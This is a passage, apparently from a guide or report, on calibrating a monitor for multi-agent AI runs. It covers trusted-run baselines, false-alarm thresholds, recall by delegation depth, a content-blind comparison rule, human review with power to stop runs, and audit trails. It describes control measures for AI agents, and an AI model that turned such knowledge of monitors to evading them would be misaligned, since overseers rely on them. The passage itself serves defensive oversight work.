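| Conditions | The task, model version, prompts, tools, permissions, harness and settings | A separate baseline for the version of the request that includes staff commission |
| Trusted runs | About 300 under these conditions for a 1% bound, each with a record of who confirmed its scope | Include runs with broken files and service outages |
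| Threshold | Set on trusted runs that the detector did not learn from | Another 300 runs for a 1% limit on false alarms |
| Error rates | Recall and false positives by depth, with their uncertainty, and the expected share of correct alarms | Report the posting subagent at depth two separately from READ |
| Simple rival | The best content-blind rule for this task, at the same false positive rate | Number of handoffs or greatest depth |
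| Review | A named person with enough time, access to the request and the power to stop the run | A finance manager, who asks HR about salary data |

The orchestrator shouldn't review its own alarms. The user can explain what the request meant, but may not have the authority to approve access to salaries. The reviewer should record each decision and the reason for it, even for false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping alarms in the audit trail, so that nobody can use the monitor to remove bad runs unnoticed.

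Many tasks will never produce 300 trusted runs. A monthly sales report has only 12 after a year, so a pattern absent from all of them could still occur in up to 22% of legitimate runs. For a task like that, the operator should base alarms on written authority and the plan, and use past runs only to decide what to review first.
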